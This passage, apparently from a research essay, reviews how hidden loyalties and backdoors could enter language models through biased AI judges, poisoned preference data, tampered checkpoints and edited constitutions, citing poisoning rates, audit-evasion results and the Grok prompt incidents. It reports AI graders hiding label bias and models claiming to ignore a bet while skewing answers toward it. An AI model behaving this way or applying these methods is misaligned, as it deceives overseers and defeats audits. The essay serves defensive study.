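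The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the paired runs. Kim and Choi sampled the policy's answers in twelve combinations. The answers changed in only two, and the evidence for those two was weak after they corrected for the number of tests. They also detected no transfer from judges built on another model family, or from larger judges of the same family. These judges had the preference and expressed it in their scores, but they favoured different strings, which did not move the policy towards the animal. This is relevant to whether a judge of different origin could serve as a safeguard.

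Kim and Choi also told judges to prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers while the policy still wrote only numbers and invented words. By the end of training, the policy's own manner had shifted reliably in six of twelve combinations. Four of these shifts matched the judge's preference and two went the opposite way, so an insider who relied on this channel could not be sure which way the policy would shift.

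### Graders that favour a name

The researchers planted the bias in all of these judges. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked instead for biases that models already have, and checked whether the models disclosed them. In one test, three AI agents graded answers: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and an agent running Qwen3.6-Max. In each run, the agent received a file with ten questions and four answers to each, and had to pick the best answer to each question. The file attributed the answers to Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all of them, and the researchers had assigned the names at random. A grader that looked only at quality would have picked each name 25% of the time.

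Each of the three agents did 250 runs on everyday instructions and 250 on mathematical proofs, for a total of 1,500 runs and 15,000 choices. All three favoured answers labelled with the names of the two larger models. There was also a smaller bias towards the grader's own company. On the proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and answers labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. Codex preferred the GPT-4o label on everyday instructions but treated those two labels equally on proofs.

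The graders may have believed that one named model was better. But when Betley and colleagues asked for ratings of the named models, Claude Opus 4.7 rated Claude 3 Opus below GPT-4o at everyday instructions, although as a grader it had picked the Claude label more often. GPT-5.4 rated GPT-4o lower but had picked the GPT label more often. The Qwen agent also favoured Anthropic's labels, although it comes from neither company, so favouring a label need not reflect own-company bias. That bias is probably real for Claude, which also showed it in other tests in the paper, and doubtful for GPT-5.4. There is no sign that anyone installed the bias, and Claude's constitution tells the model not to privilege Anthropic's interests when it helps people. The bias would therefore not count as a secret loyalty.

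Another model read the graders' visible commentary from all 1,500 runs. It found no run in which a grader mentioned possible label bias or gave a label as a reason for a choice.

That result is less damning than it sounds, because the commentary was often just a progress report. In one printed example, Codex said it had picked the strongest proofs and was writing the output file. The graders didn't mention their bias, but they didn't give detailed false reasons either. Betley and colleagues did not check the agents' private reasoning or commands in this test, and a reviewer might have found more there.

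Another of their tests did examine reasoning. Models had to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, after the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often reasoned that they would ignore the bet, then revised their estimate until it fell on the side that sent the donation. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often admitted that they were taking the donation into account. How much a developer can learn from a judge's reasoning therefore depends on the judge, and the developer would have to test this before relying on the reasoning.

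### Reading the reasons, reading the data

A reviewer who reads a judge's explanations is looking for a stated bias. In Magistrali and colleagues' main experiment, the judge gave only probabilities, so there were no explanations to read. In the grading experiment, the judge wrote text, but the text didn't reveal the bias. Shuffling the names and counting the choices exposed it at once, and a similar test would work for any suspected beneficiary. However, someone has to suspect the right beneficiary first.

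Removing the irrelevant information worked better than asking for fairness. Telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for an objective assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

Reading the training data seems no more promising for a human reviewer, since a list of numbers that a cat-loving judge preferred looks like any other list. Even when the data is ordinary prose, a careful reader can fail to see what it will teach a model. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine-learning researchers to predict what unexpected behaviour a dataset would cause. The participants were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model scored 86% on the same 64 datasets.

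Software can sometimes recover preferences that people reading the data miss. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a tool that searches for the written instruction that would make a model most likely to produce a given dataset. If a teacher wrote the numbers under an instruction to love cats, the search should end near that instruction. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered text named the right animal. The tool also worked on real preference data that the researchers had filtered with a scoring rule much like the one Magistrali and colleagues used, so it might well have caught their judge. It was less reliable when researchers had biased the teacher by altering its internal activity instead of its instructions. The tool was tested on fixed datasets, not on GRPO rewards. A developer could try it on rewards only if the pipeline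 kept the answers together with their scores.

### From a favourite animal to a loyal model

A policy loyal to a person would have to take that person's side, and it isn't clear that these experiments transmit attitudes for or against anything. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies used teachers that liked the animal, so they cannot tell whether the student acquires the liking or only the concept. A model that merely mentions a politician more often might also criticise that politician more often. Kim and Choi found some support for this worry when they varied the judge's instruction in six combinations. The preference passed in five when the judge was told to love the animal, but also in three when it was told to hate it and in two when the instruction only mentioned it. The judge's attitude seems to matter, but part of the signal comes from mentioning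 the animal at all.

For a conditional loyalty, the policy would also need to learn when to act on it. Dubiński and colleagues, who name secret loyalties as a reason for their work, showed that a condition can pass through unrelated data. Their teacher models answered in French for 95.5% of prompts that contained a certain kind of name. Students trained on the teachers' number sequences did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for other prompts. But these students learned from the teachers' probabilities for each number, which are far more informative than a choice between two finished answers. A student trained only on the numbers needed a dataset 50 times larger and peaked at 17%. Nobody has shown that a condition can pass through a judge's choices, and the small effects for simple preferences suggest that it would be hard.

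The choice of person or company would also matter. Magistrali and colleagues picked three animals for which the judge already showed a measurable preference, but DPO barely transferred the preference for one of them. A preference for a little-known official or company might affect the judge's choices too little to change the policy. Even a clear preference for a person would not amount to loyalty, just as the LASR model's bias toward Britain did not, because no test required the policy to act on it during someone else's task.

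## Poisoned preference data and downloaded judges

A developer that trains on feedback often gets part of its pipeline from outside, for example by downloading a public collection of comparisons, a finished reward model, or a base checkpoint (the saved weights from which its own training starts). The supplier can tamper with any of these in advance without access to the developer's systems, but has to guess how the developer will use it.

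### From altered comparisons to a biased reward model

A reward model usually learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry rule, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the labels. An answer with a lead of 1 point should win 73% of the time.

Suppose that some pairs of answers are equally good, except that one answer praises a certain brand. If the praising answer wins a share $q$ of these pairs in the training data, the reward model learns to add a bonus of about $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ for the praise. Now suppose an attacker adds 1,000 such pairs, all won by the praising answer, to a dataset of 100,000 honest comparisons. If only 100 of the honest comparisons are such pairs, and the praising answer wins half of them, it wins 1,050 of 1,100 overall.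 The bonus is then about 3.0, which is enough for the praising answer to win 95% of otherwise equal comparisons. If 5,000 of the honest comparisons are such pairs, again evenly split, the praising answer wins 3,500 of 6,000. The bonus is then about 0.34, and the praising answer wins only 58% of otherwise equal comparisons.

The attacker added 1% in both cases, so the overall share of poisoned data is not very informative unless one also knows how much honest data covers the same subject. An obscure company is easy to favour at this step but hard to favour at the next, because of the sampling limit.

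### Brands and causes

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) followed an attack from poisoned preference data to the trained language model. They added comparisons to two public datasets, one built from Reddit votes and the other collected by Anthropic. The additions came to 1% of the Reddit comparisons and 4.6% of Anthropic's. For each of six targets (Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, Antifa and refugees), they tried to produce favourable mentions in one set of runs and hostile ones in another, which made 24 attacks across the two datasets. They trained the reward model on the poisoned data and also trained the starting policy on the preferred answers in it.

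The reward models' accuracy on clean comparisons stayed at about 72% and 73%, so a buyer who ran only the standard test would have noticed nothing. The poisoned reward models scored the planted answer above the one people had originally preferred about 88% of the time on Anthropic's data and 90% on Reddit's. Reward models trained on clean data did so 22% and 65% of the time. Poisoning therefore explains only part of the 90% on Reddit's data, where the clean models' rate was already high, probably because another language model wrote the planted answers and they were better than many Reddit replies.

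In each of three rounds, the researchers had the policy write 32 answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best one, and fine-tuned the policy on the picks. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions kept rising and reached at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts at favourable mentions, the policy ended up praising the target in response to at least 95% of the test prompts. Hostile mentions were harder to produce, and five attacks ended at 3% or less.

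The most successful attacks would also have been the easiest to notice, because even brief testing would expose a model that praises Shell in reply to almost any question. Baumgärtner and colleagues call this over-aggressive and leave it to later work to limit the mentions to suitable prompts.

Their results also give a rough idea of what the attack requires at each stage. It succeeded whenever the starting policy already made the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. At that rate, if mentions were spread evenly, a batch of 32 answers would contain at least one about 82% of the time, compared with 3% for a target mentioned once in a thousand answers. With one exception, the attack succeeded only when the reward model preferred the planted answers at least 82.8% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that someone who can poison only the reward model needs a target that the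 policy already mentions often. That seems plausible, but it's an extrapolation, since every attack had poisoned both stages.

The researchers also ran a partial test of the opposite case, using a clean reward model to rank a poisoned policy's answers. The reward model picked few answers with the mentions the attacker wanted until most of the answers contained one. The researchers therefore suggest that developers get their comparisons and example answers from different sources.

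### A trigger that fades between stages

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker with a different goal. The attacker is one of the people who label comparisons, and wants the finished model to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contains a secret word.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Altering 0.5% of the comparisons (212) cut its accuracy at recognising the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the trigger word was present. Without the word, its accuracy stayed about the same, even with 10% of the data poisoned. Corrupting the policy took much more poisoned data. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the trigger worked only once about 5% of the data was poisoned, or 3% when the attack covered a single harmful topic. The single-topic attack spread little to other topics.

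The effect weakens between the two stages because the attacker loses control. An attacker who labels comparisons chooses which of two existing answers wins, but during reinforcement learning the policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can neither supply a harmful answer nor correct a score. The trigger also has to appear in the training prompts. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer would reuse the prompts from the comparisons and would not check the labels, but a buyer might use different prompts and check the labels.

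They thought altering 5% of the comparisons was probably impractical. That is right for one labeller among many, who would have to alter more than 2,000 of them. But a supplier who provides the entire dataset can alter as large a share as the buyer's checks will miss.

Once the model did learn the trigger, the trigger also worked on topics that the poisoned data had never covered. Fine-tuning on the same data without reinforcement learning did not produce this generalisation. Feedback may therefore be a good way to generalise a behaviour, even if it is a poor way to introduce one. This matters for any loyalty meant to work outside its training examples, although a password that switches off refusals is very different from a loyalty.

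### Poison at more than one stage

Commercial post-training has several stages, and their data may come from several suppliers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested the effect of poisoning more than one stage. The researchers trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters, first on example answers and then on comparisons. The second step used either DPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy against a reward model. The planted behaviour was again compliance with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

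| Poisoned example refusals | Poisoned comparisons | Second stage | Harmful answers to triggered prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | none | not yet run | over 90% |
| up to 4% | none | DPO | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | DPO | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | DPO | 100% |
| 2% | none | PPO | near zero |
| none | 5% | PPO | near zero |
| 2% | 5% | PPO | high, but none in the smallest model |

An unpoisoned second stage seemed to remove the backdoor, but poisoned comparisons could bring it back. The paper concludes that developers who test each stage separately will underestimate the danger, because each attacker seems to have a negligible effect alone. The PPO results support this, but the DPO results only partly do, since an attacker who poisoned 1.5% of the comparisons and nothing else got 92.8%. The poisoning percentages refer to datasets of different sizes (the first column counts only the 4,500 refusals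 among 24,500 example answers), so one can't add them up into a single budget.

The PPO result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding. Rando and Tramèr got a working trigger by poisoning 5% of the comparisons, while the 2026 team's attack had almost no effect with the same share unless they also poisoned the example answers. Rando and Tramèr had poisoned their supervised data too, but this may not explain the difference, because they say the attack works without it. The two teams used different models and measured harm differently, one with a clean reward model's scores and the other by reading the answers. Settling the question would require rerunning both set-ups side by side.

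Two further results suggest that suppliers would need to coordinate to combine their attacks. Separate attackers' backdoors did not strengthen each other when they used different triggers, and with DPO the later one dominated when both triggers appeared. In a three-stage pipeline, a clean DPO stage in the middle largely suppressed the backdoor planted through the example answers, so a poisoned reward model could no longer restore it. A developer who uses unrelated suppliers and keeps signed records of each dataset's origin makes the combined attack harder to arrange.

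### Does scoring by rule shut the attacker out?

The same paper excludes GRPO on the grounds that it is robust to poisoned comparisons, but this is true only when a fixed rule supplies the reward. Some training runs meet that condition. In *Euston* (2026), software checked each final answer to a true-or-false question against the known solution. No model took part in the scoring, so there was no judge for the policy to exploit or for an attacker to compromise.

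*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used a reward model to score answers. Poisoned comparisons can bias such a reward model, and GRPO will then train the language model on the biased scores.

Replacing the reward model with a general-purpose judge changes the attacker's entry point again. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes safety training that uses a judge's probability as the reward, with no trained reward model. Such a run needs no comparison data, so a supplier of comparisons cannot poison it directly. But the judge itself was trained, quite possibly on comparisons, and a developer who downloads it inherits any lasting effects of that training. The poison would have to survive an additional step, passing from the comparisons into the judge's general behaviour and from there into its scores. Neither paper tested this longer chain, so the attack remains a possibility that has not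 been demonstrated.

Even strict rule-based scoring protects only against poisoned feedback. If the starting checkpoint already has a planted behaviour, a rule that checks sums would not normally penalise it.

### When honest judging amplifies the bias

A supplier of the starting checkpoint can plant a behaviour that later training spreads. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues described earlier, training on honest rankings by GPT-4.1 spread the word "AI" to all of a model's answers. They call this alignment tampering, because the model being trained skews the comparisons it is trained on.

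In 41% of the comparison pairs, the winning answer contained the word and the losing one didn't, while the reverse occurred in 0.12%. When people labelled answers by the same procedure, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. Because the labels recorded only which answer won, not why, the reward model trained on them picked up a bias that its teacher did not have. It scored the answer with the word higher in 77% of otherwise similar pairs.

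Using a better judge didn't help. When four outside reward models, none of which favoured the word, were used to choose the best of several answers, the word still became more frequent. The team found that nine other planted tendencies also increased, including promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, but they tested these only by selecting among finished answers, without training on the selected ones.

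The effect depends heavily on which model's answers are compared. When Hahm and colleagues used the skewed comparisons to train two other models in which the word was not linked to quality, the word's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. Selling someone the comparisons therefore has a much smaller effect than selling them the model.

Known remedies had drawbacks. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the word to at most 59% and 67% of answers, but the policies trained with them beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third, the policy won more than 90% of comparisons, but the word spread to every answer. A statistical test for the two distinct kinds of answer detected the tampering, but its false-positive rate was 56%.

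Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the word to answer quality by training the model to answer poorly whenever it left the word out. A buyer might well notice a checkpoint that answers badly half the time. A weaker link had a smaller effect, raising the word's frequency from 11% to 33% when a reward model chose among 16 answers. It remains an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training without anyone planting them.

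### Tampered checkpoints for coding agents

In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a research paper in which backdoors planted in two open-weight models reached success rates of up to 96.2%. Some of the tampered models beat the clean version on standard tests, which would give people a reason to download them.

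These backdoors came from example answers, with no judge involved, so they don't show that feedback can carry such a behaviour. But they show that good test scores are no evidence of a clean checkpoint, and a developer choosing a judge from a public site would probably go by test scores. Microsoft had already noted, in *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), that a poisoned model behaves normally under almost all conditions. More encouragingly, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can find suspicious edits in a model's weights.

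### What a supplier can and can't know

A supplier can learn a good deal from public sources. Popular datasets are public, many developers publish their training methods, and Syros and colleagues point out that anyone who runs a coding agent can see how it presents information to the model. The details that a supplier can't see, but an insider could look up, are mostly the ones that decided the outcome in the experiments above: the buyer's training prompts, how often its policy mentions the target, and which honest stages come before or after the poisoned one.

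*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests a way to predict which flaw in its judge a policy will exploit first. The measure combines how often the policy produces a pattern with how often the judge wrongly accepts it. It was right in all 12 of the main runs in which a policy exploited a flaw, while the judge's error rate alone was right in 6. Someone who sells a tampered judge knows its error rate but has to guess how often the buyer's policy will produce the pattern.

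A supplier also can't limit an attack to one victim. Syros and colleagues assume that an attacker loses all control over a model after publishing it and cannot choose who uses it or where. The same file goes to the intended victim, to hobbyists and to security researchers, who can examine it for as long as they like. A planted behaviour that has to work whoever the buyer is must be fairly simple, such as a constant slant or a response triggered by a fixed cue. Every attack in this section produced one of these two. A broad loyalty would depend on the buyer's policy model and on later training that the supplier never sees.

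This reasoning applies only to downloads. A contractor who labels comparisons for a buyer may see the buyer's prompts and its policy's answers. A company that rents out a judge as an online service receives every answer it scores and can change the judge between runs, and the buyer has no weights to inspect. The small *Autorubric* run depended on a supplier of this sort, since its whole reward came from a Gemini model. Such a supplier's position is much closer to an insider's than to that of someone who uploads a file and waits, and none of the poisoning experiments gave the attacker that position.

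## Changed constitutions and prompts

Unlike an outside supplier, an employee who can edit the constitution doesn't have to guess how the pipeline works. The employee also needs little technical skill, because the constitution is in plain English. The effect of a changed sentence depends on where the developer uses the constitution and how the model that reads it interprets the sentence.

### Where the words enter training

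In the 2022 method, the model used the principles to rewrite its own answers, and the judge used them to compare answers. Each comparison used one of the 16 principles, chosen at random, so a single altered principle would have applied to about 11,400 of the 182,831 comparisons.

Suppose the altered principle always made the judge prefer answers that praised a certain company, while the other 15 gave it no reason to prefer either. Among pairs that differed only in the praise, the praising answer would win with probability

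$$\frac{1}{16}\cdot 1+\frac{15}{16}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.53$$

By the Bradley–Terry rule, the reward model would learn a bonus of about 0.13 for the praise, compared with 3.0 in the earlier example of an obscure brand. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that the researchers drew principles at random because this had made their reward models more robust. Random selection would also have diluted this kind of tampering. It would not dilute tampering with wording that goes with every comparison, so that wording needs closer review than any single principle.

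The arithmetic no longer fits Anthropic's practice, because the current constitution is a long continuous document rather than a list to draw from. Anthropic also uses it in more ways. Besides example answers and rankings, Claude now writes conversations in which the constitution might be relevant and, according to Anthropic, data that helps the model learn and understand the document. A changed sentence could therefore reach the policy without passing through a judge, if the policy trains on text explaining the sentence or on answers that another model wrote to fit it. Such answers can show behaviour that the policy would never have produced unprompted, so the sampling limit that constrains a biased judge doesn't apply to them. If a loyalty did get in this way, the policy would have learned much of it by imitation, as in direct fine-tuning.

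OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is less directly tied to training. Anthropic writes its constitution primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a text written mainly for people and taught to models by various methods. A sentence slipped into the Model Spec would presumably change a model only after someone turned it into training examples or grading criteria. An insider at such a company might do better to alter those examples or criteria, which the public never sees.

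### One principle in place of many

Kundu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested how much the principles given to an AI judge affect the reward model trained on its choices. They first wrote principles against five specific traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and trained a reward model on the judge's choices under these principles. They then replaced the principles with nine wordings of one general idea, that the judge should choose whatever is best for humanity. In one version, they kept the questions, answer pairs and judge the same, so any difference between the two reward models came from the principles.

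The researchers tested the general principle and the specific ones on nine sets of multiple-choice questions about these and closely related traits. On some sets, the general principle did almost as well. It did worst on insistence on a personal identity, where it led to the intended answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. A general principle can therefore affect traits it doesn't mention, but less reliably when they are only loosely related to it.

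Among reward models of 6.4 to 175 billion parameters, the general principle seemed to work on these traits only at the largest size. Judges have become far more capable since 2023, so the smaller models' failures shouldn't reassure developers.

The team then trained three policies from the same starting point and on the same prompts, each against a different reward model. Two reward models used the good-for-humanity principle, one of them with human judgments of helpfulness added. The third used the 2022 constitution. Both good-for-humanity policies expressed much less interest in power and survival than the policy trained with the 2022 constitution. In crowdworkers' comparisons, the one with helpfulness data was also almost as harmless as that policy, although the good-for-humanity principle does not mention toxic or illegal content.

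As a side effect, both good-for-humanity policies declined to express an opinion when asked whether they would say that their country should welcome immigrants, and they stayed neutral on nearly all the other statements about politics, religion and ethics. None of the nine wordings mentions politics or expressing opinions, so a colleague reviewing them would probably not have predicted this effect. That makes it the most relevant result for tampering. However, the reward models in this comparison were also trained on different questions, so the principles may not have been the only cause.

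Kundu and colleagues see a potentially huge problem in their own approach. The model has to interpret a general principle, and its interpretation presumably depends on the pre-training data in some complicated way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that a resulting bias could be hard to detect before deployment. An insider might get a vague sentence past reviewers, but could not be sure how the model would interpret it either. Kundu and colleagues found that detailed principles gave finer control over particular behaviours, but a detailed principle that favours someone is also much easier for the insider's colleagues to recognise.

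### A constitution turned upside down

The good-for-humanity experiment used well-intentioned principles, but *Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used four that called for harmful behaviour. The researchers substituted these for a harmless constitution and trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to follow them, so that it would produce harmful text for testing other models' safeguards. The model's harmfulness scores rose in almost every category. For illegal and unethical content, the average rose 77.3%, from about 1.85 to 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5.

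The procedure therefore does not depend on the principles being good. Kundu and colleagues had already called the method dual-use, and this result demonstrates it. The result is weaker evidence about the judge. Training included an imitation stage before reinforcement learning, so some of the increase came from copied examples. A single larger Llama model both ranked the answers for training and graded the results, so the policy may partly have learned to suit that grader. A small check by human experts supported the grades. The team acknowledges that it worked mainly with one model family at one size.

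Fang and colleagues think the training drew out harmful behaviour that earlier safety training had suppressed, rather than creating it. If so, the result is weak evidence that similar training could produce loyalty. Pre-training data includes plenty of harmful text, which a model can reproduce once training stops discouraging it, but a pre-trained model is unlikely to already have a disposition to serve one particular official or company. The trained model was also openly harmful, and nobody tried to make it hide the harmful behaviour or limit it to cases where it would benefit a particular party.

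### A clause that colleagues can read

The most direct way to tamper would be to write the loyalty into the constitution. In an October 2025 essay, Banerjee considers both a plain and a concealed version of such a clause.

An attacker could change the constitution to name the beneficiary openly, but this works only if the constitution is private or everyone who reads it is part of the plot. At a company where many employees can open the file, one curious reader is enough to expose the change. Banerjee therefore recommends giving many employees read access and requiring several people to approve each edit. For the same reason, Banerjee rated a plain loyalty clause in a system prompt (the developer's instructions that a model receives before a conversation) as implausible.

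In the concealed version, the clause would carry a meaning that human readers could not see. Banerjee thinks the attacker would probably have to fine-tune the model first so that it recognised the hidden meaning. This would remove most of the reason to target the constitution, because the attacker would need access to the weights, would have to get the altered model accepted for use in the pipeline, and could have used the same access to train in the loyalty directly. Banerjee counts AI feedback among the more plausible routes, but this argument seems to make the concealed clause less plausible.

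A sentence could also seem reasonable to everyone who reads it, yet lead the judge to favour one party. The good-for-humanity experiment makes this conceivable, because readers could not have inferred its side effect, neutrality about politics, from the principles. But that neutrality is a simple, uniform habit, and it came from a whole set of principles that pointed the same way. Neither Kundu and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested whether an innocent-looking sentence could produce favouritism towards a chosen beneficiary. Since reading a proposed edit would not be enough to rule this out, a developer could test the edit by having the judge score the same answers under the old and new wording, with the names of likely beneficiaries swapped.

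### The published text and the text in the run

Banerjee's argument about the plain clause assumes that colleagues read the same text that the pipeline uses. The public can be less sure of this than employees can. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the description was not in the system prompt and that the model seemed to have learned it in training. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and in January 2026 Anthropic published its full constitution.

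The text had shaped a commercial model, but for about two months people outside Anthropic knew about it only because the model had memorised it. The text Weiss recovered was about 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the published constitution was more than 35,000. The two may be different versions, or he may have recovered only a part. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a loyalty, but the public cannot tell exactly which words were used to train Opus 4.5.

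This kind of extraction is a poor way to audit a judge, because a model can recite a text only if it was exposed to that text in training. When a judge applies the principles and the policy receives only scores, the policy is never trained on the text of a clause inserted in the judge's copy, so it cannot recite that clause.

Anthropic now calls the constitution the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, and promises to keep an up-to-date version online. The January 2026 edition is dated and names its lead authors, Askell and colleagues, so anyone can compare a later version with it line by line. But the current page covers only mainline, general-access models, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. These are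 supposed to be consistent with the constitution, but someone who reads only the constitution can't check that they are.

In an interview with Lawfare, Askell said one reason to publish the constitution is that when a model behaves badly, people can check whether the company intended the behaviour. Publication helps less with a secret loyalty. If Claude began to favour a certain bank, the published text would show that this was not official policy, but not whether someone had planted the behaviour or training had produced it by accident.

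OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and its change history. Anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final updates. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the public version may not include every detail, but promises that it is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends. In its 2026 account, OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and adds that it does not cover every internal policy distinction. The Spec also contains a promise relevant to hidden favouritism. OpenAI says it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

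*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI has also released for how well its models follow the document. The tests cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of representative examples. They suit a search for general departures from the text, but would probably miss a narrow loyalty that acts only in rare conditions. A failed test would be weak evidence of tampering, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour it hopes to reach within three months, and so expects some mismatch.

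An outsider can read each company's declared text, compare its versions and test the released models against it, but neither company gives outsiders a way to confirm which text a judge received in a particular training run. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, which records a discussion among about 15 people working on AI safety on the evening after the constitution's release, recommends more transparency about the process of character training. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* raises a related worry that models a company uses only internally might follow a different specification that puts the company's interests first, in which case a good public specification would offer little reassurance.

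Zvi argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic could not change the document silently, because future models will learn about the earlier version from discussion of it in their training data. He would still like Anthropic to commit to at least consulting Askell and the latest Claude Opus about every change, and to saying so publicly if it overrides either. His argument is fairly convincing for the published document, where readers would notice a change anyway. It doesn't apply to a judge's private instructions if nobody outside has seen the original wording, because the training data would then contain no record of it.

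### Grok's prompts in 2025

The best-known real cases of unauthorised changes to a model's instructions involved xAI's system prompts. Deleting a bad line from a system prompt ends its effect at once, because the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. If the line was used in training, deleting it doesn't undo the changes it has already made to the weights.

In February 2025, users who read Grok 3's visible reasoning found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder and its engineering lead, wrote on X that a new employee had added the instruction without asking for confirmation, thinking it would help. He said that Musk was not involved and that the company reversed the change once users pointed it out. Even if this account is right, the instruction protected the reputation of the company's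 owner and reached the public before anyone with authority had approved it.

On 14 May, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects, such as baseball. Musk had often made similar claims about his native country. In a statement the next day, xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the modification had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person responsible.

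xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review. It also promised a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

The published prompts were not the only influence on Grok's answers. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, separate from the underlying language model. The update had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok more likely to echo extremist posts by users. xAI said it had removed the code and restructured the system. A judge in a feedback pipeline also depends on surrounding code, and a review of its constitution alone would miss a similar change to that code.

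Grok 4, released the next day, had a habit of consulting Musk's views, which was the behaviour that looked most like a loyalty. When Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Associated Press and other news organisations reported the pattern. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt and thought it was probably unintended.

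xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk might have said. xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. That may have stopped the searches, but a new prompt does not remove a tendency from the weights.

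None of these incidents has been shown to result from someone using a judge to train a loyalty into a model. In February and May, employees or others with access changed prompts. The 8 July posts followed a code change, and xAI described the searches for Musk's views as unintended. No public evidence contradicts that description, but outsiders can't inspect the training records that would show whether it is true.

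In both February and May, someone at a leading AI company changed the instructions of a model in public use without proper approval, and by May a review process was already in place. It is hard to say whether a judge's instructions would be easier or harder to change. A training run may involve more specialists who would notice an odd edit, but it lacks Grok's millions of users, who noticed the February instruction in the model's reasoning and the May one in its replies. A policy trained on a judge's scores never receives the judge's instructions, so its reasoning could not reveal them in the same way.

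## Direct fine-tuning and the first narrow secret loyalties

None of the judge experiments so far produced a model that acts on someone's behalf under set conditions, but researchers have produced one by fine-tuning directly on chosen examples, without a judge. The main evidence is *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, which Lamerton and Roger published in May 2026. Its results are a benchmark for whether a model trained through a judge could act as reliably, keep to one beneficiary as closely and escape audits as often.

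### What the models learned to do

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) on about 60,000 conversations. The models learned to favour one politician by encouraging users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, even towards serious harm. In other conversations, the models were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants.

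This loyalty is narrow, but it is more flexible than a typical backdoor, which responds to a fixed phrase. The model has to recognise a situation that users can describe in many ways. The researchers still decided in advance how it would help the politician.

On new conversations resembling the training data, the models acted on the loyalty about 70% of the time when the situation called for it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the conversations, and the researchers checked 50 of its labels by hand. They agreed with 45, and the other five wrongly marked a conversation as loyal. They confirmed 12 of 14 conversations labelled loyal when the situation called for it. If the same proportion of all such labels were correct, the true rate would be nearer 60%, but 14 conversations are too few to establish this.

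### What the contrasting examples contributed

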